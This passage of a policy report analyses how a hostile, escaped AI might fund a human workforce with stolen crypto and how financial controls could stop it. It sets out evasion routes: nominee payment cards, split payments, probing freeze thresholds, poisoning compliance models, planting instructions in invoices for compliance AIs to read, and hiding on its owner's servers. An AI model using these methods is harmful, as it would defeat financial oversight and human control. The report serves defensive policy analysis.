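All of these examples involve payers who managed to pay somebody. If a bank blocked a transfer and the recruit lost interest, there was no fire, no arrest and probably no report. A small group that ran out of money and dissolved would also leave few traces. Case studies therefore make financial controls look weaker than they are, by an unknown amount.

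The known cases may also make payments look easier to trace than they are, because researchers know mainly about recruits whom the police caught. Those who got away may have been more careful. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, while ICCT could attribute only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia in four years. Many cases become public only after an investigation ends, and 29 of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its latest update had happened before the new monitoring period.

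Prosecutors also have more reason to charge people who knew they were helping a hostile state, so the share of recruits who didn't know may be higher than court records suggest.

### How an AI's payroll would differ

IS and Hamas relied on cash, which an AI can't hand over without a helper. Cash also made them vulnerable to bombing and to attacks on couriers. An AI's crypto savings can't be destroyed by bombing a building, and arrests might not cut off its access to them. According to the UN Security Council (2026), the Afghan branch of IS lost about $100,000 in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom, because only the people the police arrested could open the wallets. An AI could keep copies of its wallet keys in several places.

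Losing income could hurt an AI's workforce more than it hurt the workforces of these states and groups. IS could tax a captive population when its revenue fell, and its fighters had beliefs, comrades and food rations as reasons to stay. Some Hamas employees stayed on at about a tenth of their old pay. An AI that hires strangers would have none of these advantages at first. It would probably have to pay close to the market rate and on time, so it might lose most of its workers if it cut pay by 50%. It could still turn to extortion, which doesn't require territory.

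An AI would have a clear advantage in recruiting. An Israeli reporter quoted in Ynet's *Small jobs, quick cash* said the Iranians fish "not with a fishing rod but with a net". The Estonian security expert Indrek Kannik told OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* that such mass recruitment rarely succeeds but costs very little. One of the main expenses for Russia and Iran is paying people to answer the messages. An AI could hold thousands of these conversations at once and send each worker a small payment, though every extra conversation would add to the risk that someone goes to the police.

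A hostile AI would often need harder work done than Russia needs from its saboteurs. RUSI points out that Russia benefits even from failed attacks, because they spread fear and keep the police busy. In Lithuania, two men travelled from Spain to burn military equipment and couldn't get it to light. A hostile AI that wanted to cause alarm could use people like that. One that needed its servers repaired would have to find competent technicians and keep them for months, and their wages would look more like an ordinary payroll than a single payment of a few hundred dollars to a stranger.

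## How many workers the remaining money could pay

Freezing half of an employer's money could ruin it or make no difference, depending on how many people it has to pay. A simple formula gives a sense of scale:

worker-years = S(1 − f)(1 − c) / w

A worker-year is one person's work for one year. S is the money a hostile AI obtains, f is the share that token issuers, banks or governments freeze, c is the share of the rest that the AI loses to laundering, and w is one worker's yearly pay.

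### The Binance theft as a payroll

The Binance theft has unusually good figures for S and f. TRM Labs put the amount stolen at $6.36 billion, and counts of the frozen share centre on about 45%. We assume that c is 20%, the steepest discount that dealers in stolen crypto advertised, and that w is $12,000 a year, or $1,000 a month, which would attract workers in many poorer countries.

1. The freeze leaves $6.36 billion × 0.55, or about $3.5 billion.
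2. Laundering leaves $3.5 billion × 0.8, or about $2.8 billion.
3. Dividing by $12,000 gives about 233,000 worker-years.

At $100,000 a year, closer to an engineer's pay in a rich country, the same money buys about 28,000 worker-years.

| Share frozen | Worker-years at $12,000 | Worker-years at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, as after the Bybit theft | 411,000 | 49,000 |
| 45%, as after the Binance theft | 233,000 | 28,000 |
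| 90% | 42,000 | 5,100 |
| 99% | 4,200 | 510 |

The payroll that the stolen money can support is proportional to the amount left unfrozen. Raising the frozen share from 3% to 45% is a large improvement in enforcement, but it cuts the payroll by only 43%, because the unfrozen share falls from 97% to 55%. Cutting the payroll by 90% requires freezing about 90% of the money, twice the share frozen after the Binance theft. A team of five earning $4,000 a month each costs $240,000 a year. The authorities would have to freeze 99.995% of the haul to leave too little to pay that team for one year.

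These figures are upper bounds because they assume that the AI eventually cashes out all the unfrozen money and spends it on wages. Thieves often can't or don't cash out. Global Ledger's *Laundering Race 2025* (2026) estimates that about half of the crypto stolen in 2025 was still unspent. If half of the unfrozen Binance money also went unspent, the 233,000 worker-years would fall to 117,000.

Few thefts are nearly this large, either. According to TRM Labs, five hacks account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion that North Korea has stolen since 2017. The other 95 averaged about $39 million each. With the same f and c, a theft of that size would pay about 1,400 workers for a year at $12,000 each, which is still a large workforce for an employer that needs a warehouse and some servers.

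### When the limit is the monthly cash-out

Workers expect to be paid every month, so an AI with billions in bitcoin could still miss a payday if it can exchange only a little at a time. If M is the amount it can cash out in a month, two formulas replace the first one:

workers paid at any one time = 12M(1 − c) / w

years the money lasts = S(1 − f) / 12M

The Bybit theft gives a rough value for M. SEAL (2025), an alliance of crypto security researchers, reported that the thieves laundered over $1 billion between February and June 2025, or roughly $250 million a month. *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026) cites a finding by international sanctions monitors that the thieves had converted all the stolen funds into ordinary currency by September, or about $200 million a month. That finding must slightly overstate the amount, since companies had frozen about 3% of the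 funds.

At $200 million a month, the AI could employ 160,000 people at $12,000 a year, or 19,200 at $100,000. The unfrozen Binance money would last about 17 months.

Under this limit, a freeze shortens the time the AI can pay its workers but doesn't change how many it can employ at once. If 3% had been frozen instead of 45%, the same 160,000 people would have had work for 31 months. Closing off-ramps lowers M, so the AI can employ fewer people but its money lasts longer. Officials would therefore do better to target brokers and exchanges if the AI needs a large workforce quickly, and to freeze its savings if it can take longer.

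The value of M is uncertain because the thieves may have got their money sooner than the blockchain suggests. SEAL explains that North Korea's Chinese launderers pay the thieves as soon as they take over the stolen crypto, and bear the loss if someone freezes it later. Late freezes therefore hurt the launderers and not the thieves, though launderers who kept losing money would presumably raise their fee, which is part of c. So far the launderers have limited such losses by spreading the money across many wallets. Of the 11,633 wallets they used after the Bybit theft, only 5% ever held $1 million or more.

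M can also be close to zero. MSMT, a group of governments that monitors UN sanctions on North Korea, describes a theft in March 2024 from the blockchain game Munchables. Suspected North Korean IT workers, including a developer on the game, took 17,414 ether worth $62.5 million. They cashed out $6,220, or 0.01%, and returned the rest the next day after talking to the creator of the blockchain the game ran on.

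Although no one had frozen the Munchables money, the thieves had trouble getting it off a small blockchain called Blast. Withdrawals through Blast itself had no size limit but required a 14-day wait. Outside services would move at most three ether at a time, so moving everything through them would have taken more than 5,800 transfers. MSMT thinks the thieves were better at writing smart contracts than at laundering and hadn't planned their escape, but a capable AI would probably plan better.

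Three ether were worth about $10,800 that day. Even under the limit that stopped the Munchables thieves, an AI could have paid a team of five with only two or three such transfers a month.

### What workers charge for legal risk

Someone who might go to prison for a job should want more money for it. A simple way to include this is

w = w₀ + pL

where w₀ is the ordinary wage, p is the chance of punishment in a year, and L is the sum a worker would demand to accept that punishment for certain. Suppose p is 5% and the sentence is eight and a half years, like Christina Chapman's for running her laptop farm. If a worker would want $50,000 for each year in prison, L is $425,000. The risk adds $21,250 to the wage, for a total of $33,250. The unfrozen Binance money would then pay for 84,000 worker-years instead of 233,000.

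On these assumptions, a credible threat of prosecution cuts the number of workers the AI could pay by 64%, while freezing 45% of the money instead of 3% cuts it by 43%. Using both would cut the number further, because the threat raises the pay per worker (w) and freezing leaves less money to pay them.

But the formula assumes that workers know the risk and weigh it sensibly. Russia's recruits evidently don't, since they burn down buildings for a few thousand dollars. And someone who believes they are installing servers for a start-up will accept w₀. If one worker in ten knew the truth and asked for the extra money, the average wage would rise to only $14,125.

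Telling workers who employs them could therefore matter more than raising the penalties. Owen and També interviewed investigators at the company ZeroShadow, who said that money mules usually want nothing more to do with a customer after learning that he represents North Korea. These were not especially careful people, since they had been willing to lend out their accounts. If a bank or exchange could identify a hostile AI's workers, it could tell them who they were working for, and those who quit wouldn't come back for any wage the AI was likely to offer.

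### Real workforces

The $2.8 billion left after freezing and laundering would last much longer for some workforces than for others. The headcounts below are round numbers and the wages are assumptions.

| Workforce | People | Yearly pay | How long $2.8 billion would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small covert team | 5 | $48,000 | 11,700 years |
| Cotra's estimate (thousands) | 5,000 | $12,000 | 47 years |
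| A chipmaker the size of TSMC | 80,000 | $100,000 | 4 months |
| US electricity companies | 400,000 | $100,000 | Less than 4 weeks |
| Timothy B. Lee's estimate (tens of millions) | 20 million | $12,000 | 4 days |
| The world's labour force | 3.7 billion | $12,000 | Half an hour |

Cotra and Lee estimated how many people an AI civilisation would need alongside its robots. One record theft could cover those people's wages for decades if Cotra is right, but the AI would need about 86 such thefts a year if Lee is right, and exchanges' wallets don't hold enough crypto to make that plausible. To pay that many workers, the AI would first have to run a large part of the economy, like the AI workforce in Karnofsky's argument.

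Freezing 45% of the money would not change the outcome for the smallest or largest workforce in the table. The AI could pay the covert team for thousands of years even after the freeze, and it couldn't pay 20 million people for more than about ten days even if it lost nothing to freezes or laundering. The freeze matters most when the payroll is close to the amount of money the AI has. For example, an AI that had to pay 80,000 engineers for six months could do so with 3% of its money frozen, but not with 45% frozen.

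### Machines, parts and electricity

Wages are only part of what a large operation costs. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, spent $40.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025 (TSMC, 2026). If its 80,000 or so employees cost $100,000 each, its wage bill would be $8 billion, about a fifth as much. The $2.8 billion would have covered 25 days of the spending on factories and equipment, with nothing left for wages. According to Capital Brief's *TSMC to spend up to USD56b in 2026 as AI demand booms*, the company planned in January 2026 to spend $52–56 billion that year to meet demand for AI chips. At that rate, the $2.8 billion would last less than three weeks.

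Money can't always buy the equipment, either. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It knows all its customers and needs export licences to sell to some of them. Large power transformers are usually built to order and can take years to arrive. A hostile AI that tried to build its own chip industry would probably face refusals and delays from suppliers long before it ran out of money to pay workers.

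A small operation would also spend far more on computing than on wages. Suppose an escaped AI rents 2,000 AI processors, as many as Sable gets in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, at $2 an hour each. The rent would be $35 million a year, or about 146 times the pay of the five-person team. Financial controls could therefore stop the AI from paying for its computing even when they couldn't stop it from paying its workers. The authorities would have to freeze about 99.3% of a haul the size of Binance's to leave the AI unable to pay a year's rent. One of North Korea's more typical $39 million thefts would leave only $31 million after laundering, which wouldn't cover the first year's rent even without a freeze.

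The AI could avoid the rent by stealing computing power or by staying hidden on its owner's servers.

### Paying suppliers

An AI can also pay for labour by buying finished goods. An AI that orders a generator indirectly pays the people who designed, assembled and delivered it, and none of them needs to know who the customer was. This greatly reduces the number of workers the AI has to hire itself, so cutting off its payroll would achieve little if its purchases still went through.

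North Korea has bought goods in this way for years. Owen and També describe a US indictment of three people who allegedly helped it launder money by using front companies to pay in dollars for tobacco products and communications equipment. The money went to bank accounts in the United Arab Emirates, Bulgaria and Thailand. Some suppliers can be paid without a bank. According to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, North Korean officials have used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and for copper, which is used in munitions.

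Financial controls can reach a supplier more easily than a worker in some respects. A generator costs more than an errand, so the payment is more likely to attract a bank's attention. The supplier also has a licence and a reputation to lose, and it has to deliver to a real address that an investigator can visit. But Owen and També warn that the paperwork for North Korea's purchases may not seem high-risk, and an AI's orders for cable and cooling pumps would look even more ordinary than a shipment of tobacco.

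### Pay that isn't money

An AI could also reward people with things other than money, and financial controls reach some of these much better than others.

| Reward | What a financial control could reach |
|---|---|
| Food, phones, tools | The payment to the shop, but not the goods after delivery |
| Gift cards | The purchase, and the card itself if its issuer cancels it |
| A share of later earnings | The earnings, when they arrive or when someone cashes them out |
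| Services that the AI performs | No payment to the worker, only the AI's own bills for computing |
| Promises of future reward | Nothing until the AI tries to pay |

If the AI gives each worker a share n of the wage in this form, the cash it needs per worker falls from w to w(1 − n). A 45% freeze would then not shrink the workforce if the AI could replace 45% of its cash wages with something it got for free. The AI would have to buy food or gift cards, so paying with them wouldn't let it hire many more workers. They mainly save the worker from having to use an off-ramp. People laundering money for North Korea in 2018 and 2019 turned nearly $1.4 million of bitcoin into prepaid iTunes cards, according to Owen and També, but a worker can't pay rent with those.

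The AI could offer workers a share of later earnings, which would cost it nothing in advance. Ransomware groups already work this way. They develop software that locks a victim's files, let other hackers use it, and normally take part of any ransom. MSMT reports that North Korean hackers have used software from one such Russian group, Qilin, since at least February 2025. Workers who accept a share need to believe that there will be earnings and that the AI will divide them honestly. The ransom could be frozen, but by then the workers would already have done the work.

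Services are the most promising substitute for money, because an AI can produce them without buying anything except computing. It could write software for a worker, prepare their legal case or trade on their behalf, and a bank would see no payment. US sanctions would forbid Americans to accept such services from an AI on the sanctions list, but enforcing that ban would require someone to notice the exchange.

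Ordinary AI systems cheaply provide most of the services that a hostile AI could offer workers instead of money. A worker who can get good legal advice for $20 a month won't spend a week moving servers in exchange for it, even if a lawyer would have charged far more. A hostile AI can get labour only in exchange for services its competitors can't or won't provide. These might be help with a fraud, which would mostly attract criminals, or work requiring skills well beyond those of the systems on sale. An AI with such skills could probably earn money as well, but it could still exchange services for labour after banks had cut it off.

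Promises like those Karnofsky describes, of a reward once the AIs are in charge, cost even less. To the worker, a promise of R in T years is worth roughly

qR / (1 + r)^T

where q is the chance that the AI will be able and willing to pay, as the worker judges it, and r is how much less the worker values money for each year of waiting. A promise of $1 million in five years, which the worker gives a 2% chance and discounts at 20% a year, is worth about $8,000 today. That is two thirds of the $12,000 wage, though again it doesn't pay the rent.

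Only an AI that operates openly can make this offer convincingly, because the worker has to believe that it comes from a powerful AI. Its promises gain value as people come to think it will win. If q rose from 2% to 20%, the same promise would be worth $80,000. Financial controls can't block a promise, but a large, public freeze might make workers doubt that the AI will ever be able to pay. An AI that relied on promises could lose more labour because of that doubt than because of the lost money.

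## Controls designed for AI agents and an emergency shutdown

Governments designed most financial controls for people and companies. Card networks, regulators and researchers have since introduced or proposed others that could apply to payments made by software. An honest agent will show a credential or respect a spending limit because its operator wants it to, but a hostile AI will do so only if it has no better way to pay.

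| Control | What it checks | Who runs it | Status in December 2026 | Would it bind an AI that doesn't cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card networks' agent credentials | Whether a known cardholder is behind the agent | Visa, Mastercard and their partners | In use and growing | Only if it pays by card as a declared agent |
| Identity proof for websites (x401) | A government ID and a biometric signature | The company Proof and websites that adopt it | Recently introduced | Only on sites that demand it |
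| Spending limits and human co-signatures | The size of a payment, or a person's approval | The agent's operator or wallet company | Available but voluntary | Yes for the operator's money, no for the AI's own |
| Customer checks for computing power | Who is renting powerful computers | Cloud companies | Proposed | Partly, because it would need a borrowed identity |
| Identity tokens for financial connections | Which person is responsible for an agent | Banks and payment firms | Proposed | Only if it doesn't pose as a human customer |
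| Circuit breakers | Unusually fast, complex chains of transfers | Central banks and payment regulators | Proposed | Yes, but ordinary wages wouldn't trigger them |
| Stablecoin freezing duties | Sanctions lists and official orders | Token issuers | US law from January 2027, with detailed rules pending | Yes, once someone knows the address |

### Proving whom an agent works for

Visa and Mastercard tie an agent to a cardholder whose identity a bank has already checked. The cardholder gives the agent a token that stands in for the card number, and the network can restrict or cancel the token without cancelling the card. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) argues that controlling the transaction now matters more than controlling the app where the cardholder talks to the AI.

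Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected to double that number within months, according to *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026). In November it launched a new version of its agent wallet, Visa CLI (*Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, PYMNTS, 2026). Common standards are still being developed. *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reports that about two dozen companies joined an alliance in August to standardise how agents get authorisation to pay.

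An AI using a nominee's card would pass these checks, because the cardholder is real and has agreed to everything. The credentials are more useful once someone has exposed the AI, because the network can then cancel its tokens and look up what it bought. They mostly cover purchases rather than wages, but that could change, as Visa's network has begun to handle stablecoin-funded payouts from businesses to people.

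*AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) describes a stricter scheme, x401, from the Boston company Proof. It lets a website refuse an agent's transaction until the site receives evidence, backed by a government ID and a biometric signature, that a particular person is behind the transaction. A hostile AI would need a helper willing to sign, much as North Korea needed Americans to look after its laptops. It could also use a website that doesn't require this evidence.

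Crypto developers have proposed similar controls for Ethereum in a draft standard called ERC-8004. *SoK*, a survey of agent payment security (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), says the standard would give agents a verifiable identity and spending limits, and let others revoke their permissions. The standard had seen little use by early 2026. It also depends on agents identifying themselves as agents, and an AI that pays from an ordinary wallet looks like any other user.

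Some firms block AI agents. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on September 8, 2026, and Amazon blocked it two weeks later. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself as an AI while browsing. Meta replied that users had to approve every purchase, but Amazon couldn't verify this. JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from its customers' accounts.

Amazon recognised an agent that hadn't declared itself, which is mildly encouraging. But Muse was a heavily publicised product that had no reason to disguise its behaviour. A hostile AI with one stolen login could imitate the account's owner, and JPMorgan's ban would then work only if the bank noticed the difference.

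### Limits, co-signatures and kill switches

Marino and Juels propose several guardrails for AI agents that use crypto. They distinguish agents whose developers give them a wallet from agents that learn to use crypto without anyone intending it. Most of the guardrails work much better on the first kind.

A spending limit caps how much of its operator's money an agent can spend. With a limit of $1,000 a month, a secretly hostile AI couldn't pay a five-person team costing $20,000, but it could still pay for 40 errands at $25 each. The limit doesn't apply to money the AI earns or steals elsewhere.

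A wallet can also require more than one signature. An AI might hold one of three keys while people hold the other two, with any two needed for a payment. The AI then can't empty the wallet by itself, which protects even a very large balance. But it can still ask a person to sign a plausible invoice. Marino and Juels want researchers to study how agents might get people to approve payments without really checking them. Human thieves have already tricked signers at Bybit into approving a transfer by showing them a false version of it on their screens.

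Marino and Juels also suggest that platforms that can freeze crypto could demand proof of human approval, such as a biometric check in a mobile app, when a transaction looks unusual. This could apply even to an AI's own wallet, because a stablecoin's issuer controls the token no matter who has the keys. This is their most promising idea against an escaped AI, but five regular payments of $4,000 wouldn't look unusual. An AI that can pass a bank's face check with a fake face might also pass the app's check.

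Kill switches for smart contracts are weaker, because the contract's creator has to include the switch and a hostile AI would leave it out. An AI could also avoid reversible transactions by choosing a currency that doesn't allow them. Workers would probably prefer such a currency, because nobody could take back their wages.

Marino and Juels also propose testing every agent before release, both for harmful behaviour with crypto and for the ability to learn to use it unaided. In December 2025, agents carried out smart-contract thefts in simulation. This shows that models are already very capable with blockchains, so the behaviour tests matter more now. But a model could pass them by behaving well while it waits for an opportunity.

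### RUSI's proposals and the Financial Action Task Force

In his paper for RUSI, Arnold recommends controls on the computers and connections that an AI needs. Under one, which he calls "compute-KYC", cloud companies would have to verify customers who rent enough capacity to run networks of AI agents. The US Commerce Department proposed a related rule in January 2024, under President Biden. According to Nover's *Banking rules are coming to AI*, the rule aimed to stop foreign customers from using American cloud services to harm the United States, including by training large AI models. James Andrew Lewis, a security analyst, thought the rule would delay China by a few years but expected China to get around it eventually. In May 2026, Arnold was still urging governments to require such checks.

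Compute-KYC targets a larger expense than wages. In the earlier example, renting 2,000 processors cost 146 times as much as a five-person team. A customer spending $35 million a year with one cloud company would also attract more attention than someone paying five contractors. But an AI could spread its copies across many small accounts, rent from a country without the rule, or stay on its owner's servers. The check would have little effect on an AI that needed only a few machines.

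Arnold's "know-your-API" standard would cover agents that connect directly to financial firms' software through an API, the interface one program uses to give instructions to another. Each agent would need a token linked to a verified person, and a bank could refuse requests without one. An AI could avoid this by using the bank's website as a human would.

He also proposes circuit breakers. If software moved money through ten countries in ten seconds, for example, the payment system would automatically freeze the chain of transfers until a person had reviewed it. This could slow a large laundering operation, but an AI paying workers wouldn't need to move money that quickly. It could avoid triggering the freeze by sending one transfer a day.

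FATF is at an earlier stage. In late 2025 it published a study of the risks that AI and deepfakes pose to financial controls. Arnold wants FATF to change two of its recommendations so that countries assess how vulnerable their financial sectors are to autonomous agents. FATF's standards bind banks only after national governments turn them into law, and an assessment wouldn't stop a payment. It could still be useful if banks learned from it what to look for.

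### What US law will require of stablecoin issuers

The strongest new legal power concerns stablecoins. Under the GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025 and which takes effect on January 18, 2027, licensed issuers must be able to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions, and must obey lawful orders to freeze or destroy their tokens. Issuers already have the technical ability to do this, but the practice was partly voluntary, and the Act makes it a condition of doing business.

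Several agencies are writing the detailed rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, finished its rule in October. It covers reserves, redemption and risk management, and leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The Treasury proposed a rule on those subjects in April. It would take effect 12 months after the final version is issued, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), so even a final rule issued today would not apply until December 2027.

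The April proposal separates an issuer's dealings with its own customers from everyone else's use of the token. FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) finds that issuers have few direct customers, mostly large institutions, and that most crime involving the tokens happens in the wider market.

| Duty | Issuer's own customers | Everyone else who uses the token |
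|---|---|---|
| Freeze tokens when the law or an order requires it | Yes | Yes |
| Check identity | Yes | No |
| Report suspicious transactions | Yes | No |

A hostile AI and its workers would normally be in the last column. The issuer would have to freeze their tokens on receiving a valid order, but it wouldn't have to find out who they were or decide for itself whether a payment was illegal. The agencies considered making issuers report suspicious payments between strangers, but decided that issuers would then have to monitor transfers worldwide to produce reports that might contain very little information. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports that in June the agencies also provisionally rejected identity checks on all users as unfeasible.

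Sanctions complicate this arrangement, because issuers are also strictly liable for violations. Sullivan & Cromwell doubts that issuers could identify sanctioned users whose wallet addresses aren't on the government's list. If OFAC listed a hostile AI, issuers would have a strong incentive to search for its wallets, though they might also freeze many innocent people's wallets to be safe.

Foreign issuers and exchanges are another gap. The Act requires foreign issuers to be technically able to obey lawful orders, but the April proposal doesn't cover them. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* that the Treasury proposed in August to extend liability under the Act to exchanges, which raised new questions about foreign tokens.

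Washington is strengthening the power to freeze funds but giving up several plans to collect information. On October 5, FinCEN (2026) withdrew two proposals, citing the administration's deregulatory agenda. One would have made financial firms verify and report certain transactions with self-custody wallets. The other would have imposed special measures on crypto mixing. Pape (2026) describes this second proposal as a tool against ransomware in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*. In November FinCEN also dropped a plan to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border payments, including crypto (Law360, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*). US issuers will be able to freeze any address they are given, but these decisions make it harder to identify which addresses belong to a hostile AI.

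### An emergency shutdown

If governments learn that an AI is hostile and still at large but don't know which accounts it uses, they could try to stop its payments by shutting down whole parts of the payment system.

Halting agent payments would be the cheapest step. Card networks could cancel agents' tokens while leaving people's cards alone. The companies that process x402 payments could also stop, with little loss, since real agents probably spend only $5,000 to $11,000 a month through them. The cost will rise as more businesses come to depend on agents. But a hostile AI could make the same transfers from an ordinary wallet or a human's bank account, so this step would mainly stop agents that obey the rules.

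Freezing suspect stablecoin addresses in bulk would reach further. Suppose ten million wallets hold a stablecoin and the AI uses 1,000 of them. A detector that finds 99% of the AI's wallets and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would produce these results:

- It freezes 990 of the AI's wallets.
- It also freezes about 10,000 innocent wallets, or ten for each one that belongs to the AI.
- It misses ten of the AI's wallets, which could be enough to pay a team of five.

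A real detector would probably do worse, because nobody has a collection of hostile AIs' wallets to train it on. The GENIUS Act could also be an obstacle, because it requires a lawful order to specify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity". A list of 11,000 addresses might satisfy that, but an order to freeze "any wallet an AI might be using" probably wouldn't.

Circle and Tether could instead pause all transfers of their tokens, which would stop the AI's payments in those tokens without any detector. It would also stop everyone else's. In China alone, people send about $2 billion a week in stablecoins from self-custody wallets, and shops in Venezuela and Bolivia that accept USDT would lose those sales. Holders might also rush to sell as soon as the pause ended. A hostile AI that kept its savings in bitcoin would lose nothing, though its workers would need another way to spend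 their pay.

Closing exchanges would make bitcoin harder to spend, but it would also disrupt other customers' trading. MEXC handled over $1 billion a day in September. Closing it for a month to block $20,000 in wages would hold up about $1.5 million of other people's trading for every dollar kept from the AI's workers. If the AI had a much larger payroll and had to cash out $200 million a month, as the Bybit thieves did, that figure would fall to about $150.

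Speed depends on whether companies act voluntarily. Tether took 37 minutes to act after the Binance theft, while the American order against MEXC took weeks and the one against Huione took months. In an emergency, officials would have to persuade companies first and complete the legal work later. Companies might hesitate because thousands of customers could sue them if the warning turned out to be wrong.

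A shutdown also has to last long enough to interrupt the AI's payments. If the AI pays its workers monthly, a week's closure between two paydays doesn't delay any wages. The AI could pay several months in advance as soon as it expected trouble. Its computing is more vulnerable, because renting 2,000 processors costs about $96,000 a day. But hosts often let customers pay a few weeks late, so officials would have to warn the hosts as well.

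Some services and governments would refuse to take part in a shutdown. THORChain's operators let stolen crypto through after both the Bybit and Binance thefts. Any exchange that stays open during a shutdown can expect many new customers, as Tudou had after Telegram banned Huione's marketplace. Governments might also doubt the warning, especially if it came from a rival that would gain from closing their exchanges. Secondary sanctions might persuade large foreign banks to comply, but probably not small crypto services without dollar accounts.

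A shutdown could cause a panic. PYMNTS's *Elliptic CEO Says AI Could Overwhelm Financial Compliance Teams* describes how a bank run could start when a visible group of customers lost access to payments or saw false balances. Companies' AI agents might then move deposits before any human had considered whether the alarm was real. A hostile AI could exploit this by faking evidence that it was using a particular bank, so that the authorities' shutdown would trigger a run on that bank.

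For these reasons, a full shutdown makes little sense against an AI that is paying five people. It might be justified for a few days if investigators had found a large workforce doing something dangerous. The shutdown would then mainly provide time to identify accounts, find the workers and switch off the AI's computers.

### When the compliance department is also an AI

Banks and crypto companies increasingly use AI to decide which payments look suspicious. In a survey that Arnold cites, 75% of British financial firms said they used AI, and they named compliance and money laundering as key areas. Simone Maini, who runs the tracing company Elliptic, told CoinDesk that the world doesn't have enough crypto compliance analysts to keep up with payments by agents. Elliptic raised $120 million to build AI tools that would do more of the analysts' work, so she has an interest in saying so. But the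 problem is real if agents make payments day and night and people still have to review the alerts.

A hostile AI could influence these systems in several ways:

- **Probing.** It sends payments of gradually increasing size and notes which ones trigger a freeze. It then keeps its wages below that level.
- **Poisoning.** It creates months of harmless transactions that resemble its future payroll, so that a system trained on them learns to treat the pattern as normal.
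- **Misleading text.** It hides instructions in an invoice or a payment reference, which the compliance model then reads and may follow.
- **Shared flaws.** The compliance system runs on a model like the hostile AI itself, and it helps deliberately, as in the scenario Christiano described.

Mao and colleagues identify 12 routes by which an attack on one part of an agent payment system can cause harm in another, some of which they consider more speculative than others. Their survey is mainly about protecting honest agents from attackers, but a compliance agent that reads documents from strangers is vulnerable in the same way.

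Probing is the most realistic of the four for an AI with no inside access, because it requires only a few accounts and some time. Arnold proposes that regulators make large financial firms hire certified testers to attack their screening systems in this way. Firms could also use models from different developers, so that one flaw wouldn't affect all of them. The final step, blocking the payment, should be left to simple code such as a stablecoin's list of blocked addresses. Text in an invoice can't change what that code blocks, though a person or a model still has to choose the addresses.

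Replacing AI with the older rule-based systems would remove some of these risks, but the Bank for International Settlements experiment suggests that banks would then miss more crime. Arnold reports that banks hesitate to use the most effective models because they can't explain the results to regulators, and he suggests legal protection for banks that try them. Regulators' demand for explanations helps against a hostile AI, because a bank that can't tell why its model approved a payment can't easily tell whether someone has tampered with the model.

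### Privacy and exclusion

Tighter controls would require companies to collect more information about everyone. One objection is that this information will leak. Arnold accepts that a stolen database of faces and behaviour could expose people to even more identity theft and fraud, and people can't change their faces after a leak. Governments might also misuse the information. Canada froze protesters' accounts, and a system built to find a hidden AI could find a political movement much more easily than it could find the AI.

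Defenders reply that investigators can look for patterns without seeing names. Arnold proposes a protected environment where banks would pool records from several countries after replacing names with codes. They could use the records only to train models to detect the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Currently, a bank in Singapore can't train its system on a London bank's transactions, while criminals can learn from any data they steal. The proposal seems a reasonable compromise for training, but a person's payments are often distinctive enough to identify them without a name, and a bank needs to know whose account it is freezing.

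The other main objection is that checks exclude honest people. Someone without a passport can't prove their identity to x401, and the Iranian lawyer on RentAHuman could presumably have proved his and still been denied access. People who rely on stablecoins because their own currency is collapsing would suffer most from bans or mistaken freezes. A rich customer whose bank account is wrongly blocked can usually pay from another, but a worker whose only savings are in a frozen wallet may not be able to buy food.

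Marino and Juels try to reduce the privacy and exclusion problems by applying their guardrails only to AI agents. They warn that excessive controls would lose the support of crypto users. But an AI can avoid a rule for agents by claiming to be a person. To enforce the rule, a company would have to make people prove that they are human, which would bring those problems back for everybody.

Governments could exempt small payments, as they already do in some reporting rules. An exemption below $1,000 would spare many poor users, but it would also exempt every $25 payment for an errand, and an AI could send a $4,000 wage as five payments of $800. Banks look for customers who split payments to stay under a limit. To catch an AI doing this, they would first have to connect the five payments to the same payer.
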